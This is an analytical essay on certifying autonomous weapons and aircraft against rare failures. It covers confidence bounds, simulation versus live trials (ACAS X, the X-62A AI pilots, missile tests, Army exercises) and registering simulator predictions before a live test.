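Take the interceptor, which must attack the wrong target on no more than one mission in 100,000. Its developers think the danger comes from a particular encounter, E, in which a friendly drone about the size of an attacker crosses its path during a chase. Recordings of air traffic around the base show that E happens on one mission in 10,000. The team stages E on a range 29 times, with a cheap friendly drone, and the interceptor never attacks it. The upper confidence bound on failure in E is therefore 10 per cent, and E contributes at most

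1/10,000 × 1/10 = 1/100,000

to the overall failure rate. The team has reached a figure of one in 100,000 with 29 live runs instead of 300,000. It didn't need to simulate anything, although simulation might have helped to identify E in the first place. The frequency of E came from watching ordinary traffic, which is much easier than flying the interceptor.

This is a good argument, and testers should use it wherever they can. But the full equation is

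P(F) = P(E) × P(F | E) + P(not E) × P(F | not E).

With the numbers filled in, it becomes

P(F) ≤ 0.00001 + 0.9999 × P(F | not E).

The 29 staged encounters give no upper bound on P(F | not E), the chance of a wrong attack on any other mission. If the team has also flown 300 ordinary missions without a failure, that chance could still be as high as 1 per cent, and so could the overall failure rate. Lowering the bound to one in 100,000 would take 300,000 flights without a failure, the same number the argument was meant to avoid.

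E's maximum contribution also takes up the whole allowance of one in 100,000. With 299 clean encounters, the team could lower that maximum to one in a million and leave nine-tenths of the allowance for everything else. The team should also account for uncertainty about how often E occurs. If friendly drones cross the interceptor's path on one mission in 1,000 during a war, E's maximum contribution is ten times as high.

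Khandait and colleagues use the same split to define a rare failure. They multiply the chance of entering a dangerous region by the chance of failing there, on the condition that failures elsewhere are negligible. This condition is reasonable when searching for failures, because finding one kind is useful even if there are others. But using it for certification would mean assuming most of what the developers have to show.

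Even if E is the hardest situation the interceptor will face, the developers cannot assume that success there means success everywhere. Li and colleagues tested eight openly available driving autopilots for two related properties. They call an autopilot rational if passing a harder test means that it also passes easier ones, and determinate if completing a manoeuvre from one starting point means that it can also complete it from any point along the way. Most of the autopilots did not have these properties. Software of that kind could avoid the friendly drone 29 times and still fail in an easier situation, for example by attacking a kite in calm weather.

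A better way to limit failure outside E is to design against it. Suppose a lock blocks the interceptor's final dash until a separate ground radar signals that it has detected something in the air. The interceptor can then attack a parked car only if the lock fails, and engineers can test a simple lock thousands of times. But the radar will also detect birds and kites, so the team still has to show that the interceptor does not attack them.

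### ACAS X and the value of recorded traffic

ACAS X, a family of aircraft collision-avoidance systems, is the best case for measuring a rare failure by simulation. MIT Lincoln Laboratory developed it for the US Federal Aviation Administration. Like TCAS, an older system used on airliners since the 1990s, it tracks nearby aircraft and tells the pilot to climb or descend if a collision looks likely.

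The engineers used radar recordings of real air traffic to build statistical models of how aircraft move when they pass close to each other. They then simulated very large numbers of these encounters, with and without the collision-avoidance system, and counted the near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The risk ratio is the number of near mid-air collisions with the system divided by the number without it.

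In a hypothetical example, if 1,000 simulated encounters end in a near-collision without the system and 100 do with it, the risk ratio is 10 per cent. A model that made all encounters twice as frequent as they really are would double both numbers but leave the ratio unchanged. A comparison can therefore be accurate despite some errors that would make an absolute failure rate badly wrong.

The Federal Aviation Administration also flew test aircraft in planned encounters. Those flights could show whether the real equipment tracked other aircraft and gave advice much as the simulated equipment did, but they could never have measured the collision rate.

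ACAS X also avoids the difficulty with failure outside E. If E is any close encounter with another aircraft, a mid-air collision outside E is impossible, because two aircraft can't collide without coming close. Engineers therefore don't need test flights to rule one out. The drone's developers can't rule out wrong attacks outside E in this way, because the drone can make one whenever anything is in view.

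ACAS X also has simpler inputs. It decides from a few numbers, such as the distance, height and speed of the other aircraft, and engineers can measure how accurate those numbers are. Aircraft obey well-understood laws of motion, and pilots are trying to avoid each other, whereas a weapon's enemy will look for encounters that the model leaves out.

Even for aircraft, the result depends on whether the model includes everything that matters in an encounter. In 2002 two aircraft with TCAS met over Überlingen in Germany. TCAS told one crew to descend and the other to climb, but an air traffic controller told the second crew to descend. Both aircraft descended and collided, and 71 people died. A simulation in which pilots always followed TCAS would not have included that accident, however many encounters it ran.

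ACAS X was also the first system on which engineers used adaptive stress testing. They already had an encounter model for estimating rates, and used the search to find out how the remaining near-collisions happened. Combining the two methods makes sense for weapons too, but estimating rates requires data like the radar recordings. A team testing the interceptor near an existing base might be able to collect such data, but a team preparing the radar-hunting drone for a war that hasn't started can't record the wartime traffic on the roads below it.

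### When the software has learned to see

Failure rates are hardest to measure by simulation for learned perception, in which trained software interprets what a camera or other sensor records. The simulator has to reproduce whatever details cause the software's mistakes, and the engineers may not know what those details are.

Suppose the drone mistakes a lorry for a radar when frost forms a pattern of bright squares on the lorry's roof. If no simulated lorry has frost, steering the runs toward failures won't reveal this one. Importance sampling can make a rare condition common only if the simulator includes it, and the same is true of subset simulation and of a program that searches for failures.

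The truck and crossroads studies leave out most of this problem. In both, the driving software receives the other vehicle's position, or its position and speed, with errors added. It never has to find a vehicle in an image, so it can't mistake a lorry for the sky. This is a fair way to test how a planner copes with errors of a known kind. But for the drone, the official mainly wants to know what errors the camera software makes and how often.

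Making simulated images more realistic may help less than it seems to. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that learned software can represent real and synthetic images differently inside its network, and then behave differently, even when the images look alike. They recommend comparing the software's internal responses to real and simulated scenes as well as the scenes themselves, then checking whether any difference affects the software's decisions, since some will not.

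Developers could feed the camera software real recordings instead of artificial scenes. This solves the problem of realistic frost if there was frost during the recording. But once the drone leaves the recorded route, the team needs a simulator again to generate the view.

### How often simulated failures happen in reality

Driving researchers have published more comparisons of simulation with reality than weapons testers have. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies that aimed to measure or reduce the reality gap in automated driving. Of these, 132 compared simulated and real results directly. Only 34 reported a safety outcome such as a collision or a near miss, and 16 had no substantive evaluation. Many of the others measured how well a simulated sensor matched a real one, or whether a simulated car followed a similar path.

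A good match on such measures doesn't show that simulated and real tests lead to the same verdict. A tiny difference in timing can turn a near miss into a collision, while a badly drawn tree may not affect the result. Lambertenghi and colleagues found that three of the 235 studies covered sensors, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes together. Even those three may not trace how an error in the sensors changes the test result.

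The 56 per cent figure for studies with direct comparisons probably overstates how common such comparisons are in the field. The review included only work about the reality gap, so it left out researchers who used a simulator without asking how accurate it was.

Lambertenghi and colleagues say that simulated failures may transfer partially, but they give no overall figure for the share that also happen in reality. They want researchers to publish every agreement and disagreement between paired simulated and real tests. This would show both false alarms, where only the simulated vehicle fails, and false confidence, where only the real one does.

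In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) built a detailed digital copy of a California test track and simulated an autonomous car turning right as a pedestrian crossed in front of it and hesitated. They varied when the pedestrian set off, how far the pedestrian walked before hesitating, and how long the hesitation lasted. Then they repeated selected cases on the track with a real car and a dummy.

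On the track, 62.5 per cent of the cases that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe, and in one the car hit the dummy. That rate is encouraging for a team looking for faults. Of the cases that were safe in simulation, 93.3 per cent were safe on the track.

They are much less encouraging for a team that wants to use a clean simulated record as evidence of safety. About one in 15 of the cases that were safe in simulation was unsafe on the track. The researchers chose the cases deliberately and tested only one scenario, so this is not the car's failure rate in traffic. But the simulator was built to match that particular track, and the scenario had three varying factors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line. An error of one in 15 under those conditions is a poor basis for claiming a failure rate of one in 100,000 over unfamiliar country.

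### Finding a failure and showing that there are none

A team can check a simulated failure by staging it on a range. Suppose a search produces 200 simulated wrong attacks by the radar-hunting drone, and the engineers sort them into ten types. They stage each type with an inert drone and a suitable lorry, and four of the ten mistakes happen again. The simulator was wrong about the other six, but the team has still found four real faults in a few days, without having to assume that the simulator was accurate or know how often any of the conditions would occur in service.

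Live checks also have limits. If the simulated drone makes a mistake in only one out of ten attempts, the team may need about 30 live attempts to conclude that the real drone makes it less often. Some failures, such as an attack on a bus in a crowded street, can't be staged in full, but a captive-carry flight can at least show whether the software selects the bus.

If a drone completes ten million simulated flights without a wrong attack, the team has nothing specific to check. The drone may be safe, or the simulator may leave out the frost, the unusual lorry or the friendly drone that would have caused a wrong attack. Neither more runs nor a better search for failures in the same simulator can show which explanation is right, because the record would be clean either way.

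Engineers can test the simulator against real failures. Whenever the real drone makes a wrong attack, they can recreate the flight in the simulator and see whether the simulated drone makes the same mistake. If it repeats 19 out of 20 mistakes, a clean simulated record under similar conditions deserves some trust. If it repeats only five, the simulator is missing most of the causes that matter. The current version of the drone has made no wrong attacks in live flight, so engineers have none of its failures to recreate. A developer who wants credit for a clean simulated record should keep data on every real failure for these tests, including failures of early prototypes.

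## What live trials and simulation have each found

Unlike the radar-hunting drone, some real programmes have had failures that engineers can compare with simulated results. A failure in a live trial is evidence against simulation only if someone had simulated the same conditions and got a better result. Sometimes nobody had run that simulation, or nobody had done a short calculation that would have predicted the failure.

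### AI pilots in a real fighter

The most complete public record of learned software flying a combat aircraft comes from the X-62A, a modified F-16 that DARPA and the Air Force use to test AI pilots. Their programme, Air Combat Evolution, began entirely in simulation. In 2020 the best AI pilot beat an F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulated contest, according to Johns Hopkins APL, the university laboratory that built the simulation. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (2022) describes DARPA's plan to fly the software on small drones next, but DARPA went straight to the full-size jet.

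Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the AI pilots learned by trial and error over what officials called "billions" of simulations. They consistently beat human pilots in simulation. But the simulations set no limits on the load on the airframe, so some of those wins may have depended on turns that would have broken a real F-16. The team added those limits before the first flight.

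Aviation Week's *X-Plane Advances New Uncrewed Combat Aircraft Design* reports that AI pilots from four organisations flew the X-62A for a total of 17 hours in December 2022. In DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the programme manager says the team met no major problems but saw "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which he does not specify.

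Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, the Air Force's own account, gives a total of 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. DefenseScoop (2024) dates the flights from December 2022 to September 2023, the month in which the AI first fought a crewed F-16. (Air & Space Forces Magazine says that all 21 came before the dogfights.)

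The 100,000 lines include too many kinds of change for advocates of live tests to use them as a measure of the reality gap. Johns Hopkins APL says that for each flight test the teams changed the AI pilots, test points, network constraints, control laws and other software on the aircraft. Some of these changes may have corrected a mismatch with the simulator, while others may only have prepared the jet for a new manoeuvre.

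Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* (2025), a case study by one of the four developers, reports that simulation and real flight "do not match one-to-one". In early flights, for example, the AI closed in too aggressively for a gunshot. Test pilots suggested tying its closing speed to its distance from the target. The engineers built that rule into the training, and precision and safety improved in the next tests.

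Shield AI's software practised millions of simulated dogfights a day, but this fault remained, and the company doesn't say why. The simulated jet may have been steadier than the real one at close range. Or the simulator may have been accurate, but the scoring may have rewarded an approach that any fighter pilot would have disliked. In that case, a pilot watching the simulation could have caught the problem without a real flight.

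Researchers can sometimes identify precisely why a controller trained in simulation struggles in real flight. In *Learning to Fly Omnidirectional Micro Aerial Vehicles with an End-To-End Control Network* (2023), a team trained a controller for a small drone in simulation, then needed about 12 real flights before it flew stably. Between flights they retrained it with different sensor noise and motor delays. Those changes point to a gap between simulation and reality, although a laboratory drone is very different from a weapon.

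### Safety pilots, limits and sensors

Two pilots rode in the X-62A on the early flights, and a safety pilot could disconnect the AI at any time. According to Kohler, nobody had to disconnect it during the dogfights, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the pilots never had to take over on the earlier flights either.

Those results came from an AI under close supervision. The aircraft has a separate system of "safety trips" that monitors more than 200 limits, and according to The Air Current, the AI had control under tightly constrained conditions. Shield AI says an engagement had to stop if the jet dropped below 10,000 feet or came within 1,000 feet of another aircraft.

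The software changed over the 21 flights, so the record for any one version is shorter. Even 21 flights of a single version without a takeover would leave an upper confidence bound of 13 per cent on the chance of needing one.

The trials also left out the hardest part of the radar-hunting drone's job. Search (2025) points out in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* that the AI received data about its opponent directly instead of having to find the opponent with sensors. The opponent's state may take fewer than 100 numbers to describe, whereas real sensors can produce megabits of data every second. The flights are therefore good evidence that flying skills learned in simulation can carry over to a real jet, with corrections, but they are almost no evidence of whether software that recognises objects in simulation will do so in reality.

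More recent flights have started to include sensing. In the HAVE HEAT campaign, an infrared sensor on the X-62A gave the AI targeting information during 27 intercepts over eight flights, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed with live sensors*. Finding a hot jet against the sky, as the sensor did here, is much easier than distinguishing a radar from a lorry.

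A 2025 project called Have Remy tried to train software to cope with an inaccurate simulator. Lockheed Martin and students at the Air Force's test pilot school taught AI pilots to dodge missiles in simplified simulations with randomised conditions, hoping that the range of conditions would cover how the real aircraft behaved. Aerospace America reports that the team developed dozens of AI pilots, moved the best on to increasingly realistic simulations, and flew at least five of them on about half a dozen flights.

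Most of the manoeuvres were what the pilots expected. In one, the AI turned left by banking right and pushing the nose down, and the crew floated out of their seats. The participants all thought that the AI's skills had carried over from simulation, but they had helped to run the project, and the missiles existed only in software. Comparing predicted and measured flight paths would provide stronger evidence than their impression.

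### Failures on the range

In fiscal 2025, the US Navy tested the AARGM-ER, a missile that homes on air-defence radars, three times against simulated air defences at China Lake in California. Only one test succeeded, according to FlightGlobal, which cites DOT&E. In one of the other two, range safety staff terminated the missile after its release.

One success in three trials is compatible with a true success rate from about 1 to 91 per cent, so the trials were useful mainly for exposing faults. The programme delayed further tests while it dealt with those faults. DOT&E doesn't expect the main operational tests until after the missile reaches initial operational capability, which the Navy plans for early fiscal 2027.

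FlightGlobal gives no simulated prediction for any of the three shots, so nobody outside the programme can tell whether engineers simulated them and expected three hits, never simulated the conditions that caused the trouble, or saw a warning in the simulator and fired anyway. A wrong prediction of three hits would be evidence of a poor simulator, while an ignored warning would be evidence of a good one.

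In July 2026, about 10,000 people tried out more than 90 technologies and concepts in a US Army exercise at Fort Irwin in the Mojave Desert. One drone had to land because it overheated, and others lost contact with their operators behind mountains, according to Sky News Arabia's *تدريبات في الصحراء تكشف نقاط ضعف الأسلحة الأميركية الحديثة*, which relays an October report in The Wall Street Journal. Kommersant's *Маневры Армии США с применением дронов и ИИ пошли не по сценарию* (2026) reports that servers overheated as well.

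Spider's Web's *Starlink przegrzał się na pustyni. Ratowali internet mokrą koszulką* (2026) reports that the commander of the 4th Infantry Division acknowledged that some equipment had overheated during Project Convergence Capstone 6. Satellite terminals slowed down in the heat, and soldiers covered them with T-shirts soaked in iced water. The Army's announcement, DVIDS's *Project Convergence Capstone 6 begins, advancing Army experimentation*, mentions the harsh conditions and calls the event a "live and simulated experiment", but it was published during the exercise.

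The Army could have predicted most of the failures at Fort Irwin without sending 10,000 people into the desert. Engineers can use a terrain map to calculate where a mountain will block a radio signal, and they can test a server in a hot room. The Army had also seen the effects of heat at an earlier exercise in Arizona, where temperatures reached 120°F (49°C) and aircraft tyres burst on the runway, according to Defense News' *At Project Convergence, the US Army experienced success and failure* (2020). The Fort Irwin failures therefore look more like missed checks than errors in a simulator.

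Other problems would have been harder to foresee. Soldiers left some batteries and transport cases behind because the drone kits were too heavy to carry to their observation positions, Fakti.bg reports, citing the *WSJ*. A simulation of a drone's endurance would probably have given every operator a full set of batteries. Live trials with ordinary soldiers are good at exposing such assumptions.

The exercise is weak evidence about learned autonomy, because the soldiers flew the drones for only limited periods and didn't make full use of their autonomous functions. The problems also didn't stop the Army from introducing the command network at the centre of the exercise. According to Lawrence (2026), in *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*, the Army began supplying the network to another large formation about two months later.

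Two older cases are often cited in this debate, and the Bradley armoured vehicle is a better argument for live tests than the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. The defence secretary cancelled the Sergeant York in 1985 after disappointing operational trials. One of its weaknesses was that newer Soviet helicopters could fire from beyond its range, but comparing the two weapons' ranges would have revealed this without a trial. For the Bradley, the Army already had computer models of what a hit would do. Critics in the Pentagon distrusted the models and pressed for shots at vehicles loaded with fuel and ammunition. After those trials the Army improved the Bradley's protection, and Congress made live-fire tests a legal requirement for such vehicles.

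### Faults found in simulation

One of simulation's clearest successes comes from civil aviation. In June 2019, three months after regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, Federal Aviation Administration pilots tried Boeing's revised software in an engineering simulator. When they simulated a fault in a chip in the flight control computer, the tail surface moved to push the nose down, and they found that a crew could take too long to correct it. Boeing then redesigned the software so that the aircraft's two flight computers would check each other.

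No airline crew is known to have met that fault in almost two years of service, and test pilots could hardly have provoked it safely near the ground. But the testers had to think of the chip failure themselves. They were also testing ordinary software, and engineers can trace through its code how it responds to a wrong value.

The Missile Defense Agency runs ground tests in which real computers and other equipment respond to simulated attacks. After a fiscal 2024 test, the agency updated its systems to address the findings, and it tested the updates in February 2025, according to DOT&E. In a separate rehearsal before its current series of ground tests, it found many problems getting the parts to work together.

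DOT&E doesn't say what the fiscal 2024 findings were, or whether flight tests had missed them. It does say that the agency often designs a flight test to demonstrate one new capability, and that flight tests, ground tests and simulations have all covered too few engagements involving several weapon systems. Firing real interceptors to look for every fault in the connections between those systems would be extremely expensive.

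In driving research, the team that simulated a hesitating pedestrian on a California test track predicted unsafe cases that then happened with a real car. The truck study found collisions that random simulation had missed, but nobody tested those cases with a real truck. The Have Remy team rejected most of its AI pilots in simulation. Some of them might have flown well, but the team avoided the risk of testing them with two people in the cockpit.

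The public record probably understates how many faults simulation finds, because those faults rarely make the news. If a real drone dives at a lorry on a range, there will be an investigation, a delay and perhaps a newspaper story, but if an engineer sees the same fault in simulation and corrects the software that afternoon, the only record may be a line in a change log. Company case studies have the opposite bias, since they tend to describe problems the company has already solved.

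### Lessons from real engagements

Combat is a third source of evidence, and it sometimes covers conditions that neither live trials nor simulation has covered. American destroyers engaged Iranian ballistic missiles aimed at Israel in fiscal 2024 and 2025. THAAD, a ground-based missile-defence system, also helped to defend Israel, and Patriot batteries faced a salvo at Al Udeid air base in Qatar. DOT&E says that flight tests and simulations had not covered all the missile types and attack sizes that the destroyers might expect to face, and that THAAD's tests and simulations still need to cover more complex attacks.

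The Missile Defense Agency's fiscal 2025 analysis of such engagements helped to improve software and identify possible additions to the test programme. According to DOT&E, the agency has also updated THAAD's radar hardware and software, and the launchers' fire-control software, in response to real events.

DOT&E adds that these updates should still go through appropriate operational tests. A combat engagement can reveal a fault in the old software, but it can't show that the new software fixes that fault without adding another. Combat can therefore increase the need for both live tests and simulation.

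Engineers also learn less from a combat engagement than from a well-instrumented trial. On a range they know what the target was and where it flew. In a war, an incoming missile that vanishes from the radar may have been hit or may have broken up by itself. The enemy chooses the conditions, so success against Iranian missiles is only partial evidence about Chinese ones. Combat can also reveal a fault only after people have died, as three did in the Patriot shootdowns of 2003.

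Engineers can also check a simulator by recreating real engagements in it. The check is fairest when they use the version that existed before the war. If they have already adjusted the simulator to reproduce those engagements, a match with the real results proves very little about its accuracy.

### Registering predictions in advance

These cases can't show which method finds more faults. Journalists and officials selected them, usually because something had gone wrong or gone remarkably well. Many results are secret, including the outcomes of the first X-62A dogfights and DOT&E's full assessment of missile defence. Few programmes publish the predictions their simulators made before a live test.

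Shield AI came fairly close to forecasting its live results. It expected its AI to win more than 90 per cent of offensive matches and lose fewer than 10 per cent of defensive ones before flying live. But these were standards for the software to meet, not forecasts of its performance in the air. The live results are secret, so outsiders could not have checked a forecast anyway.

A programme could make the comparison fair by registering its predictions in advance, as medical researchers register a trial before they treat the first patient. For the radar-hunting drone, this could work as follows.

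1. The simulation team gives an independent office its predicted results for each planned condition, along with the software versions and a list of the faults it expects. The list includes faults that engineers have already fixed because of simulation.
2. The range team plans and flies its trials without seeing the list.
3. The office compares the two sets of results.
4. The range team tries to reproduce any simulated faults that it didn't find by itself.

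When a real drone fails in a way nobody predicted, engineers rerun the simulator under the conditions of that flight. If the simulated drone fails too, the simulator could have revealed the fault, but nobody had tested those conditions. If it doesn't, the simulator leaves out something that contributed to the failure.

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up in 1996, exposing a fault that simulation could have caught before launch. Its engineers had left the real guidance units out of their full simulations. When investigators later ran the guidance software with data from the actual flight, the simulation reproduced the failure.

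Registered predictions would also show whether a simulator is better than a cruder guess. Suppose the simulator predicts that the drone will hit 75 per cent of radars over farmland, while a sceptic expects the desert rate of 92.5 per cent to hold there. If the team gets 14 hits in 20 flights, that result is about 73 times as likely under the simulator's prediction as under the sceptic's. The official would then have a good reason to prefer the simulator's hit rates, at least over farmland.

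The two lists of faults can even give a rough idea of how many remain. If the range team finds *a* real faults, the simulation team finds *b* that the range team can reproduce, and *c* appear on both lists, then the total is about

a × b / c.

With eight faults found on the range, 12 in simulation and four in both, the estimated total is 24. The two teams have found 16 different faults, so about eight are still missing. Ecologists use the same method to estimate fish numbers, by marking some fish and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch. The estimate will be too low if both teams tend to find the same conspicuous faults, and it leaves out any fault whose cause is absent from both the range and the simulator.

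Secrecy makes registration harder but doesn't rule it out. The office could keep the predictions in a secure file and publish the file's digital fingerprint, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file. People with the right clearance could later confirm that the predictions hadn't changed, and the office could publish how many came true without revealing the predictions themselves.

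Wrong attacks are too rare for this kind of scoring, because the simulator and the sceptic would both correctly predict none in 20 flights. The team could register predictions about near misses instead. On a captive-carry flight over a town, the drone's software might score 300,000 vehicles for their resemblance to a radar. If the simulator predicts 30 scores above 0.50 and the real camera produces 600, the simulated town lacks most of what the software scores as radar-like. The team would learn this before the drone had attacked anything. A match would be encouraging, but the software could still go from low scores to a wrong attack without any near misses in between.
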